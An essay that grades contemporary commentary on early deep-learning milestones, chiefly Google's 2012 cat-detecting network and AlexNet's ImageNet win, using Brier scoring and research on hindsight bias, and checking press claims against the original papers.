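# How well commentators read the early milestones of deep learning, 2010–2016

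## What neural networks were in 2010, and how to score a comment on a result

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple units, on large amounts of data. In 2010 only a minority of machine-learning researchers were interested in it. Over the next six years it produced several results that people treated as milestones, either then or later. A Google network learned to pick out cats in unlabelled pictures. Another network won an image-recognition contest called ImageNet by a wide margin. Others were used in a public demonstration of speech translation. The London company DeepMind trained a program to play Atari video games, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the strongest human players of the board game Go.

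Researchers, reporters and forecasters had to say right away what each result meant. A *reading* is a dated statement of what a result shows or what will follow from it. Many readings from those years survive, and by December 2026 enough has happened to grade a good number of them. Grading them fairly requires some knowledge of how the field looked in 2010.

### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who did most to develop deep learning, compare the weights to knobs. Training a network means setting these knobs, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them.

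The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, uses the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network receives the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Its weights start at random, so its first answers are useless. The training program shows it a picture of a 2, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This backward calculation is called *backpropagation*. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. After many pictures, the network gives high probabilities to the right digits, and researchers test it on pictures not used in training.

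Because people have labelled every picture with its digit, this is supervised learning. Labels take human labour, which is why unsupervised learning, or training on data without labels, has always been attractive. One way to do it is to train a layer of units to reconstruct its own input. A layer that manages this has picked up some of the structure in the data, although nobody has told it what the data show. (Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, matters later, for games.)

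### Why most researchers had set neural networks aside

In most computer vision in 2010, an engineer wrote a program that turned raw pixels into a list of *features*, such as edges at certain angles, and a fairly simple learning method then sorted images by those features. LeCun and colleagues use a dog to explain why this step is needed. Two photographs of a Samoyed in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background look nearly identical. The features therefore have to ignore the pose but preserve what distinguishes the dog from the wolf. A deep network can learn such features, with early layers responding to edges and later ones to parts of objects, but most vision researchers, including Jitendra Malik, doubted that learned features could compete with the ones they designed by hand.

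Researchers had reasons to doubt neural networks in 2010. In the 1990s, a system built around one read more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States, but later attempts on larger and more complicated images went badly. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, a method that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two categories. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Robot Vision* (2018) lists the technical objections. The error signal tended to fade as it passed back through many layers. Theorists had shown that a shallow network can approximate any function, which made depth look unnecessary. Nobody could guarantee that training would find the best weights, whereas support vector machines had much firmer theory. Many feared that training would get stuck in a *local minimum*, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although far better settings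 exist. LeCun and colleagues reported in 2015 that this is rarely a problem in large networks, but that was not widely known in 2010.

Some of the resistance was social. In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières write that the "symbolic" school of AI, which built programs from explicit rules, had long mocked and ostracised neural-network researchers. According to *Deep Nets* (2018), these researchers sometimes had trouble publishing at all. Lee took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking of neural networks as a backwater.

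Small datasets and slow computers also held the networks back. Caltech 101, an image benchmark (a fixed test on which systems compete by score) that many vision researchers used, had about 9,000 pictures. A team led by Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, with 14 million labelled pictures, in 2009, but it attracted little attention. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) traces the complaint about slow machines back to the networks of the 1950s and 1960s. Graphics chips, made for video games, could train a network 10 or 20 times faster than before, but the chipmaker Nvidia had offered a convenient way to program its chips for other work only since 2006. In 2009 researchers used such chips to set a record on a small speech-recognition benchmark.

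The ingredients existed by 2010, but hardly anyone had put them together. The general dismissal of neural networks seems fair as a judgment of the networks of 2008, which did not win on the tests that vision researchers cared about. One reader commenting under Lee's article goes further and argues that the conventional wisdom was right, because none of the parts worked until someone combined them. The mistake was to assume that the same judgment would hold for much larger networks with much more data.

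In 2010, the few researchers who still believed in neural networks quite likely also believed that unlabelled data was what the networks had been missing. Around 2006, a group that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together revived interest in deep networks through *pre-training*, which meant training each layer on unlabelled data first and using labels only to adjust the finished stack.

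### Five questions about a result

A comment on a new result can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another, so it helps to put the same five questions to each reading:

1. Is the result real?
2. Why did it work?
3. How far will it extend?
4. How soon will the next step come?
5. What will it change in practice?

The cheque reader of the 1990s shows that a commentator could be right on one question and wrong on another. The result was real, since banks relied on it, and it worked because the network learned its features from examples. A sceptic who said in 1998 that the method would work on digits but fail on photographs was right for about fourteen years and then wrong. An enthusiast who predicted success on photographs within five years was right about how far the method would extend but wrong about when. Either could have been correct about the practical effect on banks, which didn't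 depend on whether the method worked on photographs.

### Forecasts with numbers, and the many without

A forecaster who attaches probabilities to a series of events can be graded exactly. If she says "80 per cent" on fifty occasions and the event happens on about forty of them, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains three days in ten, a man who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

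Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that takes account of both things. In the form now usual, one takes the gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.) Here are three invented forecasts for a single year:

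| Invented forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats a professional at a certain board game | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| A phone maker sells offline speech translation | 0.6 | did not happen (0) | 0.36 |
| A certain hospital stops hiring radiologists | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and a third of that is about 0.14. Somebody who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Somebody who rounded the same hunches to certainties (yes, yes, no) would have got two out of three right but scored 0.33, worse than the person who always answered 50 per cent.

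Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed, and this one does. If I think an event is 70 per cent likely and say so, my expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If I claim to be certain, it rises to 0.30, which is worse.

A single forecast cannot be scored this way. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, gives the example of a person who put the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s at 7 per cent, or at 98.6 per cent. Nobody can prove either figure wrong, because the absence of such a war rules out only an estimate of 100 per cent.

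Most readings from 2010 to 2016 contain no numbers. People made them in interviews, talks and news stories, using words like "soon" and "could". A grader might translate "could" into 40 per cent, but would then be scoring their own estimate rather than the commentator's. Graders can therefore use only four coarser grades: right, wrong, partly right, and too vague to grade.

The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues contains an example of each. They expected "many more successes in the near future" because deep learning needs little engineering by hand and so benefits from more data and computing power. Both the prediction and the reason were right. They expected much of the progress in vision to come from systems that use reinforcement learning to decide where in a picture to look. This was wrong, as the main advances came from other methods. On language, they thought that recurrent networks,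 which take in a text one word at a time, would become much better once they learned to attend selectively to parts of it. This was partly right. Selective attention did turn out to be the key, but the transformer, the design that came to dominate, is built out of attention and has no recurrence. Finally, they wrote that major progress would "ultimately" come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. This is too vague to grade, even though it sounds prescient in 2026, because it has no date and no test of what would count as complex reasoning.

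### How a grader goes wrong

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was, is the best-studied hazard. In his first experiment, Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred. For three of these groups, the sentence was false. Students who read no such sentence gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons across his materials, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

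Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The speech-recognition record of 2009 likewise looks like an obvious signal to anyone who knows what came next.

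Trying to set aside knowledge of the outcome helped little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how other people who did not know the outcome had answered, and the average gain was 8.7 points. With Ruth Beyth, he also asked people to forecast events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their forecasts. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A commentator's memory of having seen deep learning coming is therefore weak evidence, and only what they wrote at the time should count.

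Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find one. I would not use Fischhoff's 10.8 points as a correction factor, but working from dated text takes little effort and is a sensible precaution even if the bias is smaller than he measured.

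A second hazard is that only some statements are still around to grade. People repeat quotations that were badly wrong or surprisingly right. In 2026, nobody quotes the researcher who said in 2012 that a result was interesting and that he would wait for more evidence. The proportion of famous remarks that turned out right is therefore a poor measure of how well experts as a group were doing. The best remedy is a survey, which records the dull answers too.

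Memoirs make the selection worse because mostly the winners write them. Lee draws on Li's memoir, in which a mentor warns her in 2007 that she has taken the ImageNet idea "way too far". The story may well be accurate, but presumably other mentors were right when they gave the same warning about other enormous projects, and no memoir mentions them.

Even the winners disagree about what happened. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues wrote that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks, the type best suited to images, until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own group had worked on these networks, objected in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, also from 2015, that they had already won a prominent traffic-sign contest in 2011, well ahead of an entry LeCun had co-written. Both statements can be true, because one group can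 win a contest while most of the field works on other methods. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Schmidhuber reports the complaint that he is "part of history not a historian", rejects it, and concedes that he appears to have a conflict of interest.

He also observes there that the history of AI depends on when one writes it. In the 1980s it would have been about theorem proving and expert systems, in the early 2000s about support vector machines and probability, and in the 2020s it has to be about neural networks. A comment's grade also depends on when it is given. In 2010 many neural-network researchers believed that unlabelled data was the way forward. In 2015 LeCun and colleagues wrote that the successes of purely supervised learning had overshadowed unsupervised learning and that pre-training was needed only for small datasets, though they expected unsupervised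 learning to matter far more in the long run. A grader that year would have marked the 2010 belief wrong. Later the same three researchers, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, wrote in *Deep Learning for AI* that the effect of pre-training on how well networks handle new examples was "very important", because it allowed very large language models to learn from unlabelled text. That makes the 2010 belief right, at least in its broad form, though nobody trains those models one layer at a time, as in the 2006 method.

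## Google's cat experiment, June 2012

The researchers who thought in 2010 that neural networks lacked unlabelled data soon had a chance to supply large amounts of it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, led a team at the company's X laboratory that trained an unusually large network on still pictures from YouTube. One of the network's units responded to cats. The team put a paper on the work online in December 2011, but almost no reporters noticed it until the following June, when it was due to be presented at a conference in Edinburgh.

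### What the network had to do

For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The frames measured 200 by 200 pixels, while most work of this kind used 32 by 32.

Their network was an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It had three identical stages of three layers each. In the first layer of a stage, each unit computed a weighted sum over a small patch of the input (18 by 18 pixels in the first stage). In the second layer, each unit pooled the outputs of a few neighbouring units, so that its response changed little if an edge moved slightly. The third layer evened out differences in contrast. The network had about a billion adjustable connections, compared with roughly 10 million in other large networks of the time.

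For each stage, training looked for the weights that made this quantity as small as possible, summed over all the inputs *x*:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ turns the input into a set of features and W₂ turns the features back into an input, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the outputs of the pooling units, where Hⱼ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit *j* and ε is a small constant. This term penalizes activity, which pushes the network to represent each picture with few active units. The constant λ, set at 0.1, controls the balance between the two terms. The formula does not refer to cats, faces or any other object.

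Each copy of the network ran on 169 machines. Five copies trained at once, each on its own fifth of the pictures, and exchanged updates through central servers without waiting for one another. The run used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days.

### Finding the cat unit

A trained autoencoder has no output that means "cat", so the team had to look for a unit that detected cats. In an NPR interview that WUOT published as *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), Ng said they guessed cats would be common on YouTube and then checked for such a unit.

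Le and colleagues assembled 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 pictures of other things. For each unit, they tried twenty evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest responses and measured how accurately each threshold separated the cat faces from the other pictures. The best unit, at its best threshold, classified 74.8 per cent of the pictures correctly.

Answering "not a cat" to every picture would have scored 64.8 per cent, so the famous unit removed a little over a quarter of the errors made by this baseline. The improvement was real. Choosing the best of many units by their scores on the test pictures inflates the result, but the same search through an untrained network, with random weights, reached only 66.0 per cent. The result for faces was stronger, at 81.7 per cent against the same baseline. When the team removed every training picture in which standard software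 found a face, the best face unit fell to 72.5 per cent, about as good as a simple filter, so the original unit had evidently learned to detect faces from the faces in the data.

The training used no labels, but the researchers found the cat unit using 10,000 pictures that people already knew to be cats. They also produced the blurry cat image that illustrated so many articles, by calculating which input would activate the unit most.

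Such an effect did not strictly require a network of this size. In the same year, Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, found face-sensitive features by clustering, a much simpler method that sorts similar image patches into groups. In Google's own comparison, a clustering method scored 72.5 per cent on faces and 68.5 per cent on cats. The large network did better, but by less than newspaper readers would have expected.

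### The test that used labels

The paper's other main result came from supervised learning. Le and colleagues took a network already trained on unlabelled pictures from YouTube and ImageNet, and added one classifier per ImageNet category on top. They then trained first the classifiers and then the whole network on labelled ImageNet pictures. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights on the labelled pictures alone.

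| ImageNet version | Previous best | Google's network, labels only | Google's network, unlabelled pictures first |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The result in the bottom row can be described accurately in ways that leave very different impressions. The press coverage reported a 70 per cent improvement, because 15.8 divided by 9.3 is 1.70. The gain was 6.5 percentage points, and the network still got 84 pictures in every 100 wrong. Guessing at random among 22,000 categories succeeds less than 0.005 per cent of the time, so the network was also more than 3,000 times better than chance.

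Popular accounts overlooked the paper's most informative result, the control network trained without unlabelled pictures. On 22,000 categories, this network beat the previous best by 4.3 points, and adding the unlabelled pictures gained another 2.2. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from training a large network on labels. On 10,000 categories, the control fell slightly short of the previous record, so the improvement depended on the unlabelled pictures. The comparisons with earlier work are a little rough because the teams split the data differently. A careful reader in 2012 could still have concluded that unlabelled data helped, but that it explained the smaller part of the headline gain on 22,000 categories.

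In Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) reported the 70 per cent improvement and wrote that they had achieved it by "taking advantage of the vast amounts of unlabeled data" on the web to supplement a limited supply of labels.

### The New York Times story, claim by claim

Most people heard of the experiment through Markoff (2012), *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, which the New York Times published online on 25 June and in print the next day. The article is better than its headline, which confuses processor cores with computers. Several of its claims can be graded separately.

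Markoff wrote that the network had done far better than any earlier effort by "roughly doubling" accuracy on a list of 20,000 items. This was a mild exaggeration, since doubling the previous best of 9.3 per cent would have required 18.6. He gave neither percentage, so readers could not tell that the network was still right less than one time in six.

Dean told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat" without being told during training what a cat was. Four days later a blogger who had given the broadcaster ABC an interview about the experiment replied, in *Google Brain* (2012), that the network "has no concept of what the images represent". Both seem partly right, depending on what counts as a concept. The network had an internal signal that separated cat faces from other things better than chance, but nothing close to what a child knows about cats. Dean also said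 there were probably other units for side views of cats. Le and colleagues report none, and when Dean described the cat unit to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, he said it had responded to cats seen head-on.

Markoff introduced the project as a simulation of the human brain and reported the scientists' impression that they had made a "cybernetic cousin" of the visual cortex. He also quoted Ng's objection that equating the network's parameters with synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". Ng's caution has held up better than the comparison. Le and colleagues gave every location in the picture its own weights, partly because this is more biologically plausible, but the network that won the ImageNet contest in October was convolutional, meaning it used the same weights across the picture.

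Reporters can hardly take all the blame for the brain talk. Dean and Ng called their network a "newborn brain" in the announcement, and on NPR Ng spoke of a simulated baby brain that wakes up and watches YouTube. (It watched nothing, in fact. It saw one still per video, so it had no motion to learn from.)

**The visual cortex by 2020.** David Bader, who directed high-performance computing at Georgia Tech, gave Markoff the story's only dated forecast. He said a model as large as the whole human visual cortex "may be within reach" before 2020. The researchers had put the visual cortex at a million times the size of their network, which implies about a thousand trillion connections. That conflicts with Dean and Ng's announcement, which gave 100 trillion for the entire adult brain.

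By either estimate, Bader's forecast was too early if he meant networks that learn, which is the natural reading. Five years after his deadline, Dean was still talking to Patel about models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. On the podcast Latent Space in February 2026, the host Shawn Wang guessed that Google's Gemini Pro had between one and ten trillion. That is at least a hundred times too small by the paper's estimate. It is perhaps close by the announcement's, but several years late. Bader hedged with "may be," and he might have meant only that computers would be able to hold a simulation of that size, which is a much easier target. Clark, in *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, mentions a 2009 IBM simulation with ten trillion synapses.

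At the end of the story, Ng said it would be fantastic if running current algorithms at larger scale were enough, but that his gut feeling was "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". He was right about the autoencoder used in the experiment, since nobody reached the systems of 2026 by enlarging it. But his remark is less informative than it seems, because almost any later invention would have confirmed it, and much of the older approach survived: layers of units, backpropagation and ever larger training runs. Ng also thought that scale helped. He told NPR that these networks improved consistently as the team went from one computer to 10, to 100 and beyond. On slides from January 2013, Ng (2013) wrote that the choice of algorithm matters, but that algorithms able to handle many features have a big advantage.

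Markoff listed image search, speech recognition and translation as possible uses of the approach. About six weeks later, in August, Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, answered the question of what a gigantic cat detector was for by pointing to the new version of Android, in which a neural network recognized speech with over 20 per cent fewer errors. He credited larger speech databases, faster computing and a better understanding of how to scale up the methods. No phone used the cat network itself, but Markoff was right that the approach had practical uses and that they were near.

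He also tied the advance to "huge clusters of computers in giant data centers". That was true of this experiment but misleading about who could do the next one. The Register (2013) reported that researchers had trained a network with more than 11 billion parameters in three days on 16 servers fitted with graphics chips. The equipment cost about $20,000, compared with around $1 million for Google's.

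### What the other outlets did to it

Most retellings were shortened versions of Markoff's story or the paper's abstract, with the qualifications cut first. Clark gave the 74.8 per cent figure for cats without the 64.8 per cent baseline. She also combined the cat test with the ImageNet test when she wrote that the network began to recognize cats after being presented with a list of 20,000 items. In The Escapist's *Skynet Surfs For Cat Pics*, the two tests become one, in which the network picks cats out of 20,000 different items with nearly 75 per cent accuracy. No such test took place, and that result would have been far more impressive than either of the real ones.

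Within three days, Gelber (2012) reported a stronger version of Bader's forecast. In *Supercomputer Learns How to Recognize Cats*, he wrote that Bader believed the project might produce "a complete model" of that part of the brain by 2020. Bader had spoken only of the scale of such a model. A complete model would also have to be correct, and nobody had one by 2020. Gelber did give the 15.8 per cent accuracy along with the 70 per cent gain, which most outlets left out, including BBC News in *Google computer works out how to spot cats*.

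Other writers described the machine as having a will of its own. According to ShortList's *Google's computer brain watches cat videos*, teaching itself to recognize cats was the first thing it "chose to do". In fact, the researchers chose to test it for cats, faces and bodies. In October, Scientific American's column *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats* corrected the reports that Google had taught a computer to recognize cats, citing Ng's remark on NPR that finding a cat wasn't the point. Owano (2012), in *Google team*, included both Ng's complaint about the brain analogy and the paper's full abstract, so accurate short coverage was possible in the same week.

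The errors persisted in later accounts. In 2014 the journalist Cade Metz was still writing of 16,000 machines and a system "twice as accurate as any previous system", in a passage that Durusau (2014) reproduced in *You Don’t Have to Be Google to Build an Artificial Brain*. In a later book, *Google Brain*, Holloway writes that the system recognized cats and "around 3,000 other objects", apparently by taking 15.8 per cent of 20,000. But an accuracy of 15.8 per cent means that the network labelled about one picture in six correctly, not that it had mastered one category in six.

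Participants also misremember details. Dean told Patel that the run used 2,000 computers and improved on the previous best by 60 per cent, but the figures in the paper are 1,000 computers and 70 per cent.

### What became of learning without labels

For several years after 2012, most of the progress in vision came from labelled data. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, describes the change in *Feature Learning Escapades* (2014). When he interned with the Google group in the summer of 2011, everyone was excited about huge autoencoders that would learn from the internet and produce features useful for any task. When he returned in 2013, colleagues were getting excellent results from large networks trained entirely on labelled data.

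The 2012 ImageNet winner, which had come in between, was trained only on labelled images. Karpathy was more surprised that researchers then removed that network's final layer, used the rest as a ready-made source of features, and beat the best methods on quite different sets of pictures. Unlabelled data had been supposed to provide such general-purpose features, but now labelled data was "successfully filling the main intended role of unsupervised learning".

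He also had an explanation for the failure. Nothing in the pixels alone marks a patch with a face as more important than a patch of grass or the corner of a ceiling, so someone who wants good features for faces without wasting effort on ceilings may have to "pay in labels". That November, *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) gave a closely related diagnosis: unsupervised methods try to keep as much information about the input as they can, while supervised learning tries to discard whatever is irrelevant to the task. But it drew the opposite practical conclusion and proposed a network in which the two kinds of learning would be compatible.

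Karpathy forecast that the dream of learning about the visual world without labels might never come true, "at least in the form we originally intended". He expected the field to train large networks on all the labels it could find, for many tasks at once, and thought he might try learning without labels again when there were masses of robots moving through the world. This was an accurate account of 2012 to 2014 and a partly correct forecast. Reconstructing random video frames did not become the way to achieve general-purpose vision, but learning without labels returned through text, long before there were masses of robots.

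Dean and his colleague Noam Shazeer told Patel that text suits the method because a program that tries to predict the next word of a document can check its guess against the actual word. The web therefore supplies trillions of training examples with the answers included. Researchers now usually call this *self-supervised* learning. Karpathy's objection probably applies less to text, because somebody thought each word worth writing down, whereas nobody chose most of the pixels in a video frame.

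Nearly a decade after his enthusiasm began, Ng wrote in a letter to readers, *Unsupervised Learning Ascendent*, that ideas about unsupervised learning had "contributed only marginally to practical performance back then". He was pleased to see self-supervised learning take hold, and credited more computation, more data and new algorithms. This fits his gut feeling of 2012 well. A reader who took the cat story to mean that labels would soon become unimportant would have been wrong for roughly six years, and then substantially right about language.

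### Whether the press overrated it

The press overrated the cat result. The network's cat-detecting unit was ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", which is an interesting laboratory finding. The result still impressed good writers years later. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, thought a network trained on labelled cats would have been impressive enough, and called the unlabelled result "much more extraordinary, and slightly chilling". By then, networks trained on labelled images were far more accurate. Taylor was more careful about predictions, and said it was too early to tell whether larger networks would get from a cat's face to the general concept of a cat.

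It is much harder to argue that the press overrated the research programme. Few general reporters suggested that it would lead to anything as large as the AI of 2026, and those who joked about the cats certainly didn't. The press's more serious mistake was to credit the results to learning without labels, as most stories did. In the paper's own control experiment, a big network trained with labels accounted for the larger share of the ImageNet gain. Google's announcement had made the same attribution, so a reporter could have avoided the mistake only by reading the results table.

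Some coverage did name scale, the more durable ingredient. Markoff gave the "sheer scale" of the software much of the credit. The Los Angeles Times, in *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats*, attributed the 70 per cent improvement to the size of the system and quoted Ng saying that "the bigger the simulated brain, the smarter you can be". That general rule turned out to be a good one, but the paper was weak evidence for it because it compared one very large network with other people's smaller ones, which also differed in design.

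The best reading of that week came from a Google employee's blog. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* presented the paper as evidence that computation had become the main limit on machine learning, after two decades or more in which it had not been. The writer argued that in the old days nobody would have known what to do with machines a million times faster. He or she ranked the paper above self-driving cars in long-term importance and saw a meaningful chance of reaching "learning abilities comparable to biological systems", but noted that the network still failed 85 per cent of the time and that a computer from 2050 would not solve the problem by itself, because many algorithmic puzzles remained. The writer worked for the company and had been hopeful about these methods since 2007, so may have been an enthusiast whose subject happened to succeed. But the post gave a reason that could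 have been proved wrong, and fourteen years of larger training runs have supported it.

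## The ImageNet contest of October 2012

Four months after the cat stories, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest. It made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up. They called their team SuperVision, but the network is now known as AlexNet, and people often date the deep learning boom from it. Hardly any newspaper readers can have heard of it that year.

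### The task and the scores

Fei-Fei Li's team had started the contest in 2010 to interest other researchers in ImageNet. Support vector machines won in both of the first two years, and the second winner barely improved on the first. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the critics of her enormous dataset had been right.

Under the ImageNet (2012) rules for the contest's third year, entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The organisers withheld the labels of another 100,000 for the test. A system could give five labels for each test picture, and it failed only if none matched the official one. The share of failures is the *top-5 error*. The organisers allowed five guesses because each picture had only one official label. If a photograph labelled "dog" shows a dog with a ball, a system that answers "ball" has not really made a mistake.

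The official results from ImageNet (2012) include several entries per team. These are the best ones:

| Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training data | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied data only | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| INRIA Grenoble and Xerox | 34.5% |

Toronto's rivals used hand-designed features, as was usual at the time. The Tokyo team submitted four ways of combining its features, whose scores differed by less than 0.8 points. Several strong groups were refining similar methods and getting similar scores.

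People usually quote the Toronto team's error rate as 15.3 per cent, but 16.4 per cent is a fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's 26.2. A single Toronto network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent. Averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4, and the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers. To reach 15.3, the team added two more networks that it had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories.

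The win was far too large to be luck. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the organisers' 2014 retrospective, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by redrawing the set of test pictures at random thousands of times. Their 99.9 per cent confidence interval was 16.0 to 16.8 for Toronto's error rate of 16.4 per cent, and 25.7 to 26.7 for the runner-up's.

### Old parts and new parts

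Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a paper for a conference that December. The network is convolutional, with eight layers of trained weights, 650,000 units and 60 million parameters.

The input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network slides every filter across the picture in steps of four pixels and records how strongly each spot matches it. After training, some of these filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour, although nobody had designed them to. Four more convolutional layers each do the same to the output of the layer before. After some of these layers, the network keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a feature's exact position matters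 less. The last three layers connect every unit to every unit of the layer before, and the final one produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Little of this was new. Backpropagation dates from the 1980s, and LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwriting. As Understanding AI points out, a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, so AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters.

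To train a network of that size, the team needed several more recent techniques:

- **A simpler unit.** Older units passed their sum through an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends, so that learning there is slow. AlexNet's units compute max(0, *x*), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. In a trial with a small network, this reached the same training error six times faster.
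- **Dropout.** During training the program switched off each unit in two of the last three layers with a probability of one half, picking afresh for every picture. No unit could then rely on particular others being present. Without dropout, the network fitted its training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones.
- **Altered copies of the pictures.** The program trained on random crops and mirror images, and shifted the colours slightly.
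- **Two graphics cards.** Each had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each card. Training took five to six days.

Hinton had helped to introduce the simpler unit in 2010 and dropout earlier in 2012. The paper also reports that spreading a larger network over two cards lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, evening out the units' brightness response lowered it by another 1.2, and overlapping the neighbourhoods lowered it by 0.3. These refinements are too small to explain the ten-point lead, most of which probably came from training a large network on a large labelled dataset, with the faster units and dropout making that feasible.

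The paper reports that the Toronto network's first guess was right 32.6 per cent of the time on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. Google's cat network had scored 19.2 per cent on about 10,000 categories, after training on 1,000 machines with both unlabelled and labelled pictures. The two teams may have split the data differently, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that Toronto's approach was ahead. Anyone who compared the two papers at the end of 2012 could have seen that labels and a well-chosen design had done more for accuracy than a far bigger computer.

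### The argument in Florence

The organisers presented the results on 12 October at a workshop in Florence. The Toronto team spoke last, for 25 minutes, with half an hour of discussion to follow. The slides by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), which have the same title as their paper, begin by explaining what a neuron is. The audience were specialists in computer vision, which suggests that neural networks were far from their daily work.

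Li had planned to stay at home in California with her baby but flew over when she saw the scores. In a memoir quoted by Understanding AI, she writes that most people in her field regarded neural networks as a kind of museum piece, kept behind "velvet ropes". The journalist Cade Metz reports that LeCun, who was also there, stood up after the talk and called the network "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". If so, it was an excellent reading made on the spot, though LeCun had worked on such networks for more than twenty years and badly wanted it to be true. Metz's book came out about a decade later, so people may have polished the wording by then.

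Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, one of the best-known sceptics, was also in the room. He had told Hinton that vision researchers would want to see results on the real-world pictures they used, and Hinton now had some. Malik recalls that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how general the result was. They asked whether a method that names the main object in a picture could also find and outline several objects, and whether other groups could reproduce the result or it was fragile. They also asked what guaranteed that training would find good weights, since it might stop at a local minimum.

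Malik wrote this down more than four years later, so his memory deserves some suspicion as well. There is better evidence for the first of his questions. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wrote only thirteen months after the workshop that participants had "vigorously debated" the significance of the result, and that the central issue was whether it would carry over to object detection. (Malik was one of the four authors.)

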